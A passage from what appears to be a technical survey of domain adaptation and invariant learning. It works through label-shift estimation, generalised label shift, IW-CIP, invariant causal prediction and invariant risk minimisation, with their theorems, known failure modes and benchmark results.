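The frequencies can be worked out from the predictions. Lipton and colleagues developed the method for label shift, where the whole input is class-conditionally invariant, but it needs only a classifier whose output is. Let C be the confusion matrix in the source, so that C[i, j] is the probability that the classifier predicts i and the true label is j. Let μ[i] be the share of target cases for which it predicts i, and let w[j] = P_t(Y = j)/P_s(Y = j) be the weight of label j. Then

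μ[i] = Σ_j P_t(Ŷ = i given Y = j) · P_t(Y = j) = Σ_j P_s(Ŷ = i given Y = j) · P_t(Y = j) = Σ_j C[i, j] · w[j].

The second step uses class-conditional invariance and can be written in matrix form as μ = Cw. Source labels give C and unlabelled target inputs give μ, so if C is invertible, w = C⁻¹μ.

Suppose half of the source cases are positive and the test above gives a positive result for 87.5% of the target. The equations are

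0.475 · w[1] + 0.10 · w[0] = 0.875

0.025 · w[1] + 0.40 · w[0] = 0.125,

and the solution is w[1] = 1.8 and w[0] = 0.2. So 0.5 × 1.8 = 90% of target cases are positive. Weighting the source errors in the same way gives the target risk, 1.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 6.5%, without a single target label. The user can also retrain with these weights to get a predictor suited to the target.

With two labels, the solution simplifies to P_t(Y = 1) = (0.875 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20). The denominator is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Here it is 0.75, so an error of one percentage point in the measured 87.5% changes the estimate by about 1.3 points. For a weak classifier with rates of 55% and 45%, the same error would change it by ten points. If the two rates are equal, C isn't invertible and the predictions carry no information about the label frequencies.

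Inverting an estimated matrix is unstable, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead minimise ½‖μ − Cw‖² over non-negative weights that give label frequencies summing to 1. These constraints at least rule out impossible answers such as a negative frequency.

### Generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues define "generalised label shift" as the assumption that some feature φ is class-conditionally invariant. Ordinary label shift is the special case φ(X) = X, which they consider unrealistic in most applications. For example, synthetic training images and real test images don't overlap at all, but a representation of an object's contours might still have the same distribution within each class in both sets.

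A constant φ always satisfies the assumption, so the assumption is useful only when φ predicts the label. If the input determines the label exactly, the perfect classifier also satisfies the assumption. This is an advantage over matching P(φ), which excludes the perfect classifier whenever the label frequencies differ.

For k labels, they prove that

|R_t − R_s| ≤ (Σ_y |P_t(Y = y) − P_s(Y = y)|) · max_y r_y + 2(k − 1) · Δ,

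where r_y is the source error rate on label y. Δ is the largest change between environments in the probability of any particular mistake, such as calling a negative case positive. Under class-conditional invariance Δ is 0. For the test above, the bound on the gap is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 when positives rise from 50% to 90%, and the actual gap is 0.06. The paper presents it as more informative than bounds that contain the unknown label rule. But Δ also depends on the target's labels, so the user still can't compute the bound without an assumption.

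Since nobody can match P(φ given Y) directly without target labels, the paper derives a condition on P(φ) alone. If φ is class-conditionally invariant, then

P_t(φ) = Σ_y w_y · P_s(φ, Y = y).

The right-hand side is the source's feature distribution after reweighting each label to its target frequency. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore modify DANN, CDAN and JAN to match the target to this reweighted source, and they re-estimate the weights during training. The modified versions outperformed the originals, and the gains were largest where label frequencies differed most.

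The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In Zhao and colleagues' example with reversed labels, both labels are equally common in both environments, so the estimated weights are all 1 and the reweighted match is perfect, yet every target prediction is wrong. The paper proves sufficiency under a clustering assumption, which requires that the feature space divide into regions, one per label, with all cases of a given label in the same region in both environments. The reversed example violates this because the region that holds label 1 in the source holds label 0 in the target. Another theorem bounds the departure from class-conditional invariance without assuming clusters, but the bound includes the target error. The theorem shows that successful adaptation implies invariance, so it can't be used to check whether adaptation has succeeded.

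### Finding the invariant components from several sources

Wu and colleagues look for the invariant feature using several labelled source environments. Their "conditionally invariant components" are features that are class-conditionally invariant across all M sources and the target, and they assume that some of these help to predict the label. Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, list invariant label distributions among the restrictive assumptions that earlier methods often rely on. Wu and colleagues' main algorithm does without that one. It is called importance-weighted conditional invariant penalty (IW-CIP) and has three steps:

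1. Train a classifier g(φ) to minimise the average source risk plus a penalty on differences in P(φ given Y) between the sources. This step alone is an older method, the conditional invariant penalty (CIP).
2. Use this classifier's predictions to solve μ = Cw for each source, which gives a set of label weights per source.
3. Train a new g(φ) with the same penalty, but minimise the weighted source risk.

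The first theorem on IW-CIP applies to any classifier h = g(φ) and any estimated weights:

R_t(h) ≤ R_w(h) + W + Ψ(φ).

R_w is the weighted source risk and W is the largest error in a source's weights, both averaged over the sources. Ψ measures the departure from class-conditional invariance. It is the largest difference between the target and any source in how often some g outputs a given answer on cases with a given label. With correct weights and exact invariance, the weighted source risk equals the target risk, as in the 6.5% calculation. The W term accounts for errors in the weights, and the Ψ term for inexact invariance.

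The second theorem compares the trained IW-CIP classifier with h*, the best target classifier that uses only conditionally invariant components. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_t(IW-CIP) ≤ R_t(h*) + Λ + 2W + Ψ(φ) + γ,

where Λ is the penalty that h*'s feature incurs on the finite source samples and γ is a sampling error. (The preprint numbers the two theorems 1.A and 1.B and the journal version 6.A and 6.B. The preprint also has the maximum weight error over sources in place of the average.) The proof uses a separate third of the data for each step. Further results give conditions under which each term is small:

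| Term | Conditions under which it is small |
|---|---|
| Λ | Large source samples, and a penalty that compares how often the classifiers g give each answer |
| W | An invertible, well-conditioned confusion matrix in every source, large source and target samples, and a CIP feature with a small Ψ |
| Ψ(φ) | The label generates the input as a class mean plus Gaussian noise with the same covariance everywhere; φ is linear; environments differ only by shifts of the class means; the sources already vary in every direction in which the target shifts; φ's class means barely differ between sources |
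| γ | Large source samples relative to the complexity of the class of classifiers and the size of the weights |
| R_t(h*), compared with the best classifier of any kind | The conditions for Ψ, with two labels equally common in the target, noise that is independent and equal across coordinates, and many informative coordinates that never shift |

If the shifts are random and Gaussian, the condition on their directions requires roughly as many sources as there are directions. Under the conditions in the last row, the extra risk from using only invariant components falls exponentially with the number of coordinates that never shift.

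### The assumption that nobody can check

The sources have labels, so a user can check most of these conditions at least roughly by comparing P(φ given Y) between sources, estimating the confusion matrices and counting examples. But without target labels, the user can't check that P(φ given Y) is the same in the target as in the sources. Wu and colleagues state that this holds only "if one is willing to assume" that conditionally invariant components exist across source and target.

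A change in the test's error rates can go unnoticed. Suppose the test was wrong on 5% of positives and 20% of negatives at every source hospital. At the target hospital, half of the patients are positive, but a new scanner makes the test wrong on 80% of negatives. The share of positive results is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 87.5%, as before. The method again estimates that 90% of patients are positive and that the risk is 6.5%, but the true risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 80% = 42.5%. Unlabelled data would reveal a problem only if the share of positive results fell below 20% or above 95%, because the old error rates could produce any share in between.

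### Exposing failures of other methods

If the assumption does hold and the label frequencies are the same, Wu and colleagues' bound from the previous section, which compares a classifier h with an invariant classifier h_inv, rearranges to

R_t(h) ≥ R_s(h) + [P_t(h ≠ h_inv) − P_s(h ≠ h_inv)] − 2R_s(h_inv)

Wu and colleagues' preprint subtracts the absolute value of the bracket, whereas the journal version keeps the sign. The preprint's lower bound can therefore never exceed the source risk, which makes it useless for this purpose.

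There is a simpler bound that is never weaker. Whenever h and h_inv disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so

R_t(h) ≥ P_t(h ≠ h_inv) − R_t(h_inv).

For the animal photographs, with shape as h_inv and background as h, the simpler bound gives 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72, which is closer to the true risk of 0.90 than the 0.53 from the longer formula. The simpler bound also works when label frequencies change, provided one computes R_t(h_inv) from the weighted error rates.

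Both bounds are weak if h_inv is inaccurate, so Wu and colleagues also apply theirs to just the inputs on which h_inv is confident. This works because φ_inv alone determines that region. The preprint states that any region will do, but the bound can fail when the region also depends on other features, as it does for the photographs in which shape and background agree. By the preprint's corollary, a predictor that agrees with h_inv throughout a region has a target risk there of at most three times h_inv's source risk. The shape predictor is wrong on 0.005/0.86 = 0.6% of these photographs in the source, so its target risk on them should be at most 1.7%, but it is 0.09/0.18 = 50%.

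In the preprint's synthetic data, CIP was only about 80% accurate, and the resulting limit on accuracy was far above the true accuracy. Restricting the calculation to confident cases lowered the limit to below 50% for some versions of domain invariant projection (DIP, the method that matches P(φ)), which showed that those versions had failed. On rotated digits, where CIP was more accurate, the limit was close to the true accuracy even without the restriction.

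### Results on digits, faces and tumours

The preprint also tests JointDIP, with the CIP feature as the trusted one, and IW-JointDIP, a weighted version that first corrects for label shift. IW-DIP is DIP with the same correction. In these tests, ERM, DIP and JointDIP train on one source, chosen to resemble the target in rotation or colour, while CIP trains on all the sources.

The digit task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST images, with a different rotation in each environment. Wu and colleagues removed half of the target's 0–4 images to change the label frequencies, and added a white bar as the label-flipping feature. The bar's correlation with the label is +0.8 in some environments and −0.8 in others, including the target. The CelebA task is to detect smiles in colour and black-and-white photographs of celebrities. The label-flipping feature is a slightly open mouth, whose correlation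 with smiling changes from +0.9 in the chosen source to −0.9 in the target. In the last row, the share of smiling faces rises from 50% to 75%.

Target accuracy, in per cent, averaged over ten datasets:

| Data and change | ERM | CIP | IW-CIP | DIP | IW-DIP | JointDIP | IW-JointDIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, label frequencies | 96.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| MNIST, flipping bar | 87.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
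| MNIST, both | 86.8 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 93.4 |
| CelebA, flipping mouth | 77.7 | 76.6 | – | 82.0 | – | 87.3 | – |
| CelebA, label frequencies | 94.1 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 93.5 | 94.8 | – | – |

JointDIP improves on DIP in the rows with a label-flipping feature. But in another CelebA setting, where the colour correlation varied less between sources, it reached 88.7%, behind group DRO, which minimises the worst risk over groups of training data, at 91.6%. IW-CIP, the method with the target-risk theorems, has weaker results. Weighting improves CIP by two points on CelebA but not at all on the digits, and with changed label frequencies IW-CIP is less accurate than ERM trained on the one similar source. Using only features that are stable across all sources reduces accuracy when one source already resembles the target.

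On the synthetic data, when the share of positives fell from 50% to 10%, CIP reached 75.7% accuracy on the target and IW-CIP reached 90.4%. But IW-CIP's accuracy on the balanced sources was only 50.3%. Its scores are almost the same as those of a predictor that always predicts "negative", which would get 90% on the target and 50% on the sources. Always predicting "negative" is a sensible way to reduce the error rate when positives are rare and the features are weak (training on target labels gave only 92.9%), but it is no use for finding the positives.

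In another synthetic experiment, every coordinate shifted between environments, so no invariant component existed, but the label frequencies stayed the same. The weights that IW-DIP uses to correct label frequencies should therefore all have been 1, but IW-DIP estimated them from CIP's predictions. It reached 54.3% on the target, compared with 87.6% for DIP, which makes no such correction.

Camelyon17 is the only dataset where Wu and colleagues did not create the shift. The task is to detect tumour tissue in small patches of lymph-node images. Three hospitals supply the labelled training data, a fourth supplies data for choosing settings, and a fifth is the target. Here DIP and JointDIP train on all three source hospitals.

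| Method | Unlabelled target data | Target accuracy (± standard deviation over ten runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.3 ± 6.4% |
| CIP | None | 71.1 ± 12.5% |
| DIP | 600,000 separate patches | 81.2 ± 8.2% |
| JointDIP | 600,000 separate patches | 82.7 ± 5.2% |
| DIP | The 85,000 test patches | 88.7 ± 5.7% |
| JointDIP | The 85,000 test patches | 91.9 ± 3.1% |

CIP does no better than ERM here, and JointDIP's advantage over DIP is small relative to the variation between runs. The choice of unlabelled data matters more. Both sets of patches come from the target hospital, but tumours are rare in the set of 600,000 and make up half of the 85,000 test patches. Matching features to the larger set therefore matches them to the wrong label frequencies, and accuracy is seven to nine points lower than with the test patches. The two sets also come from different slides, so label frequencies may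 not explain the whole difference.

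## Finding the invariant feature from several training environments

Wu and colleagues compare P(φ given Y) between labelled sources. Comparing P(Y given φ) on the same data shows which features predict the label in the same way across the training sources, and it requires no target data.

Suppose a second source supplies animal photographs in which the background matches the label 92% of the time instead of 95%, while shape still matches it 90% of the time. An animal on a cow-like background is then a cow with probability 0.95 in the first source and 0.92 in the second, while a cow-shaped animal is a cow with probability 0.90 in both. Someone looking for a stable feature would therefore discard the background, even though it is the better predictor in both sources. Pooling the photographs would hide the change, because the background would match the label 93.5% of the time in the combined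 data. With about 1,200 photographs from each source, the three-point difference is three standard errors, so the change is easy to detect when the features are already known. Finding a stable feature is much harder when nobody has listed the candidates.

### Testing every subset of variables

Peters and colleagues designed their method, invariant causal prediction, for tables of measured variables, such as patients' test results. It has three steps:

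1. For each subset of the variables, fit a linear regression that predicts the label from that subset.
2. Test whether the residuals, which are the differences between labels and predictions, have the same distribution in every environment. Accept the subset if the test finds no difference.
3. Return the variables that belong to every accepted subset.

Suppose the table includes all the label's direct causes, and the environments don't change how the label depends on them. Then the test wrongly rejects the set of direct causes with a probability of at most 5%, or whatever level the user sets. If the set passes, the intersection in step 3 contains only direct causes. So at the 5% level, with a probability of at least 95%, every variable the method returns is a direct cause.

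But the method may return too few features. Applied to the animal photographs, with a test suited to two labels, it would consider four subsets. Background alone fails the test. Shape and background together also fail, because a cow-shaped animal on a camel-like background is a cow with probability 0.32 in one source and 0.44 in the other. Shape alone passes, but so does the empty subset, because half of the animals in each source are cows. The intersection of the accepted subsets is therefore empty, and the method returns no features. A third source with more cow-shaped animals and the same relation between shape and label would fix this, because the share of cows would change and the empty subset would fail. A user who only wants to predict labels could skip the intersection and take the accepted subset with the lowest error, but would then lose the guarantee about causes.

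Arjovsky lists three drawbacks of testing every subset of variables. The computation grows as 2^d · d³ for d variables, and 30 variables have over a billion subsets. If the data satisfy the model only approximately, the tests can reject every subset, which leaves no predictor. In images of animals, no fixed set of pixels has a stable relation to the label, because the animal can appear anywhere in the frame.

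The test can also reject a useful variable because the label has become noisier. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X1 is a cause of the label and X2 is an effect of it:

X1 = noise with variance σ², Y = X1 + noise with variance σ², X2 = Y + noise with variance 1.

One training environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. The regression weights are:

| Variables in the regression | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
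|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X1 has the same weight in both environments. But its residual variance doubles from 10 to 20, so, with enough data, invariant causal prediction rejects X1 along with the other subsets. Matching P(φ) would also reject X1, because the variance of X1 doubles too.

### Invariant risk minimisation

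Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns φ from the raw input instead of choosing among columns, and it tolerates changes in the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues state it as an optimisation problem with two levels:

minimise Σ R_e(w(φ(X))) over φ and w, summing over the training environments e,

subject to: in each training environment, no other classifier on top of φ has a lower risk than w.

The outer level optimises for accurate predictions, and the inner level requires a single classifier to be optimal in every training environment. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the best prediction at a feature value depends only on the average label there, so the inner level requires E[Y given φ] to be the same in all training environments at the feature values they share. For labels 0 and 1, this is label-rule invariance. A constant φ also meets this requirement if the label frequencies are the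 same in every environment, but the outer level excludes it because it predicts badly. For the two sources of animal photographs, the solution is the predictor that uses shape alone.

Solving this problem directly is hard because checking a single φ requires a separate minimisation in each environment. An alternative is to fit a linear classifier in each environment and penalise the distance between the classifiers, but gradient descent can't follow this penalty to its minimum. If φ contains X2 multiplied by a small number c, the fitted classifiers offset the scaling with a very large weight on that column. The distance between them therefore grows as c shrinks, and drops to its minimum only when c is exactly zero.

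The practical version, IRMv1, lets φ output the prediction itself and asks whether multiplying all predictions by a constant w would reduce the risk in any environment:

minimise Σ [R_e(φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero if w = 1 is already the best multiplier. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

For the photographs, let the labels be +1 for cow and −1 for camel, and let the loss be half the squared error. Suppose the predictor outputs +a for a cow-like background and −a for a camel-like one. The derivative is a · (a − c_e), where c_e is the background's correlation with the label in environment e. This correlation is 0.90 in one source environment and 0.84 in the other, so only a = 0 removes the penalty in both. If the predictor uses shape instead, the correlation is 0.80 in both sources, and a = 0.80 removes the penalty in both.

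### Colored MNIST

In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on a task they called Colored MNIST. The label is 0 for digits 0–4 and 1 for digits 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Arjovsky gives the results as averages over ten runs:

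| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Best possible predictor from the digit | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 lost about 17 points of training accuracy and gained about 50 points in the test environment, although nobody had specified that colour was the unstable feature.

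The comparison is less impressive because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, the original experiment selected IRMv1's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment and did no such selection for ERM. They repeated the experiment with randomly drawn settings for both methods and squared error as the loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they chose the IRMv1 network with the best training objective, as a user without test labels would have to, its test loss was notably worse than that of always predicting zero.

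Arjovsky notes that matching P(φ given Y) across environments could in principle work as well as IRM on this task, because the digits have the same distribution and the labels have the same frequencies in all three environments.

### Low training error and invariance give low target error

Arjovsky proves that a stable label rule makes low training error carry over. Let the loss be between 0 and C, and suppose that:

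- in training, the expected loss at every feature value is at most δ_ERR;
- for any two possible environments, including the target, the label distributions at every feature value differ by at most δ_INV in total variation distance.

Then R_t ≤ δ_ERR + C · δ_INV.

The proof uses the label-rule step from the earlier total variation bound. At each feature value, switching from training labels to target labels adds at most C · δ_INV to the expected loss.

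Like that earlier bound, this one is exact for the background of the animal photographs, where it gives 0.05 + 0.85 = 0.90.

Low average training error does not guarantee low error on the target. At the source clinic with dense and faint shadows, the average error was 4.8%, but the error on faint shadows was 30%. The theorem therefore gives a bound of 30%, while the target clinic's actual error was 18.8%. If the error is bounded at every feature value, the guarantee holds however P(φ) changes, provided that every feature value in the target occurs in training.

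The guarantee depends mainly on invariance across all environments. Arjovsky says this can't be verified in advance, or achieved without further assumptions, because nobody has data from every environment. A user can only measure how much the label rule varies among the training environments. For the background, that variation is 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03. A user who treated this as δ_INV would conclude that the target risk is at most 8%, when it is actually 90%. IRM is useful to the extent that its constraint on the training environments implies invariance in other environments.

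### A mixture that the penalty accepts

IRMv1 can select a predictor that uses an unstable feature, even with arbitrarily large λ and unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues show this for environments structured like the animal photographs, where one feature matches the label 90% of the time in every environment and the reliability of the other varies between environments.

Consider predictors that output +a if shape and background both indicate a cow, and +b if only shape does. By symmetry they output −a and −b in the corresponding camel cases. If the background mismatches the label with probability β, the penalty is zero when

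a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

For this to hold at two different values of β, the constant terms and the coefficients of β must match separately. The coefficients give 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the predictor uses only shape, and the constant terms give a = b = 0 or a = b = 0.8. If a + b = 1.25, the constant terms give either a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, or a = 0.294 and b = 0.956. The two predictors with a + b = 1.25 use the background, yet their penalty is zero in every environment of this form.

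The penalty does not rule them out because their errors cancel. In the source where the background is 95% reliable, the average label is 0.988 when both features indicate a cow and −0.357 when only shape does. The predictor gives 0.956 in the first case, which is too low, and 0.294 in the second, which is far too high. Multiplying all predictions by a number above 1 would help in the first case and hurt in the second, and these effects balance exactly. The original IRM constraint rules out this predictor because it lets each prediction change separately.

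The next table gives half the average squared error for the two sources of photographs and for the case Kamath and colleagues study, where the background is 80% and 75% reliable. The target's background is 10% reliable in both cases. IRMv1 here means its limit for very large λ.

| Predictor | Sources 95% and 92% | Target | Sources 80% and 75% | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.07 and 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
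| Exact IRM (shape only) | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 (the mixture) | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 picks the mixture because it has a lower training loss than shape alone. IRMv1's target loss is still half of ERM's in the first case, but it does worse than ERM on the target in the second. The mixture's prediction always follows the shape, so its target risk under the 0/1 loss is still 10%. Its confidence is wrong, though, because it drops when the background disagrees with the shape and rises when the two agree.

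Adding training environments doesn't help if the background stays reliable in all of them. Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 keeps choosing the mixture unless the average mismatch rate is at least about 0.29. When they trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these proportions, IRMv1 lost the advantage over ERM that it had on the original task, and the two had about the same test loss.

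Finite samples cause a different problem, because the exact constraint requires equality between environments and estimates from samples are never exactly equal. Kamath and colleagues imitated this sampling error by slightly shifting the proportions in three environments, for example from 0.25 to 0.245 and from 0.10 to 0.105. With a very large λ, the only predictor left was the one that always outputs zero. The weight λ therefore has to be finite and should grow with the amount of data, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled rule for choosing it.

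### Two stable features with different worst cases

Even the exact version of IRM can choose the wrong feature if more than one feature has the same relationship to the label in every environment. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the inputs X1 and X2 can each be −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone, and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone. The average label given both inputs varies between environments, so IRM's constraint excludes predictors that use both.

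The loss, half the average squared error, is 0.47 for X1 in every environment. For X2 it is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ is between −1/6 and 1/3 and determines how often X2 is zero and so carries no information about the label. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM picks X2, whose loss can rise to almost 0.50 in other environments.

This is the same weakness as in the clinic example, where the label rule stayed fixed but the hard cases became more common. Requiring P(φ, Y) to be the same in every environment would select X1. But if the label frequencies differ between environments, no feature meets this requirement. The paper concludes that the right condition depends on what one knows about the possible environments.

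### How many environments the linear case needs

The number of training environments matters because a combination of unstable features can look stable across a few of them. Suppose two spurious features are each normally distributed with variance 1, independently given the label. In one source, their means are 2 and 1 for cows and −2 and −1 for camels. In another, they are 1 and 2 for cows and −1 and −2 for camels. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the two sources, but the sum of the features has mean 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both. A predictor that uses the sign of the sum is wrong 1.7% of the time in both sources, so IRM selects it over one that uses shape. If the means change sign in the target, the predictor that uses the sum is wrong 98.3% of the time.

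A third source in which both features have mean 1 would rule out the sum, because its mean there would be 2. No other weighted sum of the two features would pass in all three sources either. Each source adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, and the three equations for two weights hold only when both weights are zero.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, turn this counting argument into a theorem. In their model the label generates a group of invariant features and a group of spurious ones, all with Gaussian noise. The means and variances of the spurious features depend on the environment, and the learner sees a linear mixture of all the features. With d_s spurious dimensions and N training environments, and apart from degenerate cases:

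- If N > d_s, every linear φ that satisfies the IRM constraint and predicts anything at all ignores the spurious features. The solution of the IRM problem is then the best predictor from the invariant features.
- If N ≤ d_s, some φ satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a strictly lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. The IRM solution therefore relies on spurious features.

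Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when N ≤ d_s, some predictor that uses only spurious features also satisfies the constraint. Like the sum above, it beats the best invariant predictor in every training environment where the spurious signal is strong enough. Images probably have far more spurious dimensions than anyone has training environments, so N > d_s is hard to meet.

The original paper by Arjovsky and colleagues has a similar but weaker theorem for linear regression. If φ has rank r, meaning it keeps r independent combinations of the d inputs, then invariance across more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments guarantees invariance across all environments. For 100 inputs and a φ of rank 10, that means more than 100 training environments. The theorem doesn't specify the rank of the IRM solution, and it gives no lower bound.

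Arjovsky proves that two environments can be enough for problems like Colored MNIST, where the input is an invertible function of a discrete cause of the label and one binary effect of the label. Suppose the effect disagrees with the label at one rate in the first environment and another rate in the second. For almost any two such rates, a φ with the same label rule in both environments must depend only on the cause, however flexible φ is. The proof requires the invariance constraint to hold exactly, so it doesn't conflict with the failure of IRMv1, which relaxes it, on such problems.

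Kamath and colleagues generalise this to environments that depend on a parameter θ, where X and Y take finitely many values. If each probability is an analytic function of θ, which means that it equals a power series around every point, then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the exact invariances. This is because an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. Continuity is not enough, because a feature could match the label 90% of the time for every θ below 1/4 and less often above it. Even infinitely many training environments below 1/4 would not show the change.

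### A nonlinear representation that changes outside training

If φ can be any function, counting equations no longer works, because φ can treat different regions of the input space differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a φ that outputs only the invariant features in regions around the training environments and all features everywhere else. A fixed classifier applied to φ's output then acts like the best invariant predictor on the training environments and like ERM elsewhere.

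These regions contain nearly all the training data. The share outside them is at most exp(−d_s · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8), where ε > 1 sets the size of the regions. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and ε = 1.5, this is about 3 in 100 trillion. The penalty is also almost zero, since it shrinks with the square of this share. We could not distinguish the constructed predictor from the invariant one using any realistic dataset.

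If a target's spurious means are far enough from all the training means, almost all of its inputs lie outside the regions, so the predictor gives the same answers as ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor gets more than about 97% of the target wrong. The paper shows that the same construction defeats several later variants of IRM, including those that penalise differences in risk between the training environments.

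This proves that the IRM objective allows such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find it. The networks trained on Colored MNIST did learn to rely mostly on the digit. But any guarantee for flexible networks would have to come from something other than a low penalty, such as a preference for simpler representations or training environments that cover the possible targets.

### When the feature determines the label exactly

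Colored MNIST has a quarter of its labels flipped, and this noise is part of why IRM works there. Because of the noise, the colour carries information about the label that the digit doesn't. That information varies between environments, so using it violates the constraint. If the digit determined the label exactly, the colour would add nothing once the digit was known, so P(Y given digit and colour) would be the same in every environment and the whole image would satisfy the constraint.

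Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study a small example. The label equals the binary feature x_inv, and x_spu is another binary feature that usually matches it. Consider the rule that outputs 1 if

x_inv + 0.5·x_spu ≥ 0.75.

The rule is right for all four combinations of x_inv and x_spu values in {0, 1}. Since it makes no errors in any training environment, no other classifier can do better there, and it satisfies the IRM constraint under the 0/1 loss. This would hold even with infinitely many environments of the same kind. But if x_spu can be −1 in the target, the rule wrongly outputs 0 when x_spu = −1 and x_inv = 1, while a rule that used x_inv alone would still be right.

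Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear classification with a fully informative invariant feature, the outcome depends on support overlap. They assume that a gap in the invariant features separates the classes and that all features are bounded in training.

| What the training environments cover | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Every combination of invariant and spurious values in the target | ERM and IRM both succeed |
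| The invariant values, but not all the spurious values | ERM and IRM both fail |
| Not all the invariant values | No deterministic algorithm can guarantee success |

The last row holds because many boundaries fit through the gap between the classes. Suppose all training cows have invariant features near (1, 0) and all training camels near (−1, 0). The rules "cow if z1 > 0" and "cow if z1 + 0.1·z2 > 0" both classify all of these animals correctly, but at (0.5, −10) the first outputs "cow" and the second "camel". Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because numerical labels determine the slope as well as which side of the boundary a point is on, and a straight line extends beyond the data.

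People usually label images by looking at the object, so Ahuja and colleagues argue that the invariant features in most human-labelled datasets contain all the information about the label. This is true of the original thought experiment with cows and camels. The simplified version in this report is an exception only because shape predicts the wrong label 10% of the time.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares ERM and IRM on finite samples. If P(Y given X) is the same everywhere and all environments have full support, the two methods approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. If the input also contains effects of the label, or features that share a hidden cause with it, ERM can stay biased however much data it has. IRM gets close to the invariant predictor for linear and polynomial models, given enough environments. If the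 IRM penalty is allowed to be as large as ε, the distance from that predictor is of order √ε and the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε². Neither method was consistently better on a version of Colored MNIST where colour depends on which images were selected and not on the label noise.

### Preferring the representation with less information

In the example with x_inv and x_spu, several predictors satisfy the invariance constraint, and a preference for compact representations can decide between them. Ahuja and colleagues choose the predictor with the lowest entropy among those that satisfy the constraint and have low training error. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a value. If x_inv is 0 or 1 equally often and x_spu matches it 90% of the time, x_inv alone takes 1 bit and both features together take about 1.47. x_spu alone also takes 1 bit, but it doesn't predict the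 label perfectly, so x_inv is the only 1-bit representation with no errors.

They prove that this works for linear classification without any overlap in the spurious features. The invariant features must still overlap, and in training the spurious features must equal a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded, continuous noise.

Low entropy alone is a bad criterion when the stable rule is complicated. If the label is the XOR of two invariant bits plus some noise, predicting it from those bits requires both, while a single spurious bit might predict it more accurately in training. The invariance constraint is then needed to exclude the spurious bit.

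In practice, the method adds the variance of the predictions to the IRMv1 loss, since low variance limits entropy. On a synthetic task with a fully informative feature and three environments, ERM had an error of 42% and IRMv1 had 45%, and adding the variance penalty to either reduced the error to 0%. With six environments, ERM with the variance penalty had an error of 2%, but adding the IRMv1 penalty as well raised it to 43%. More environments therefore don't reliably help when the two penalties have to be balanced.

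### Conditions under which IRM is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that the exact IRM problem can give the lowest possible worst-case risk without assuming linearity or Gaussian noise. The input has two parts, X1 and X2. The set of possible environments contains every distribution with a given P(Y given X1), so everything else can change arbitrarily. Under squared error, four conditions are sufficient:

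1. Every continuous φ with a stable label rule in the training environments also has a stable label rule in all environments.
2. The training environments together cover all possible values of X1.
3. φ has at least as many dimensions as X1.
4. The probability density of Y given X1 is continuous.

The main step is to show that any φ with a stable label rule in all these environments must be a function of X1. The best predictor from such a φ can do no better than the average label given X1, which also has the lowest worst-case risk. The example with two competing stable features doesn't contradict this, because its environments vary in only one parameter. In the larger set of environments that Toyota and Fukumizu consider, at most one of the two features would remain stable.

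For classification with cross-entropy loss, the theorem replaces the fourth condition with the requirement that at least two labels be possible at every value of X1. This excludes the case where the invariant feature determines the label.

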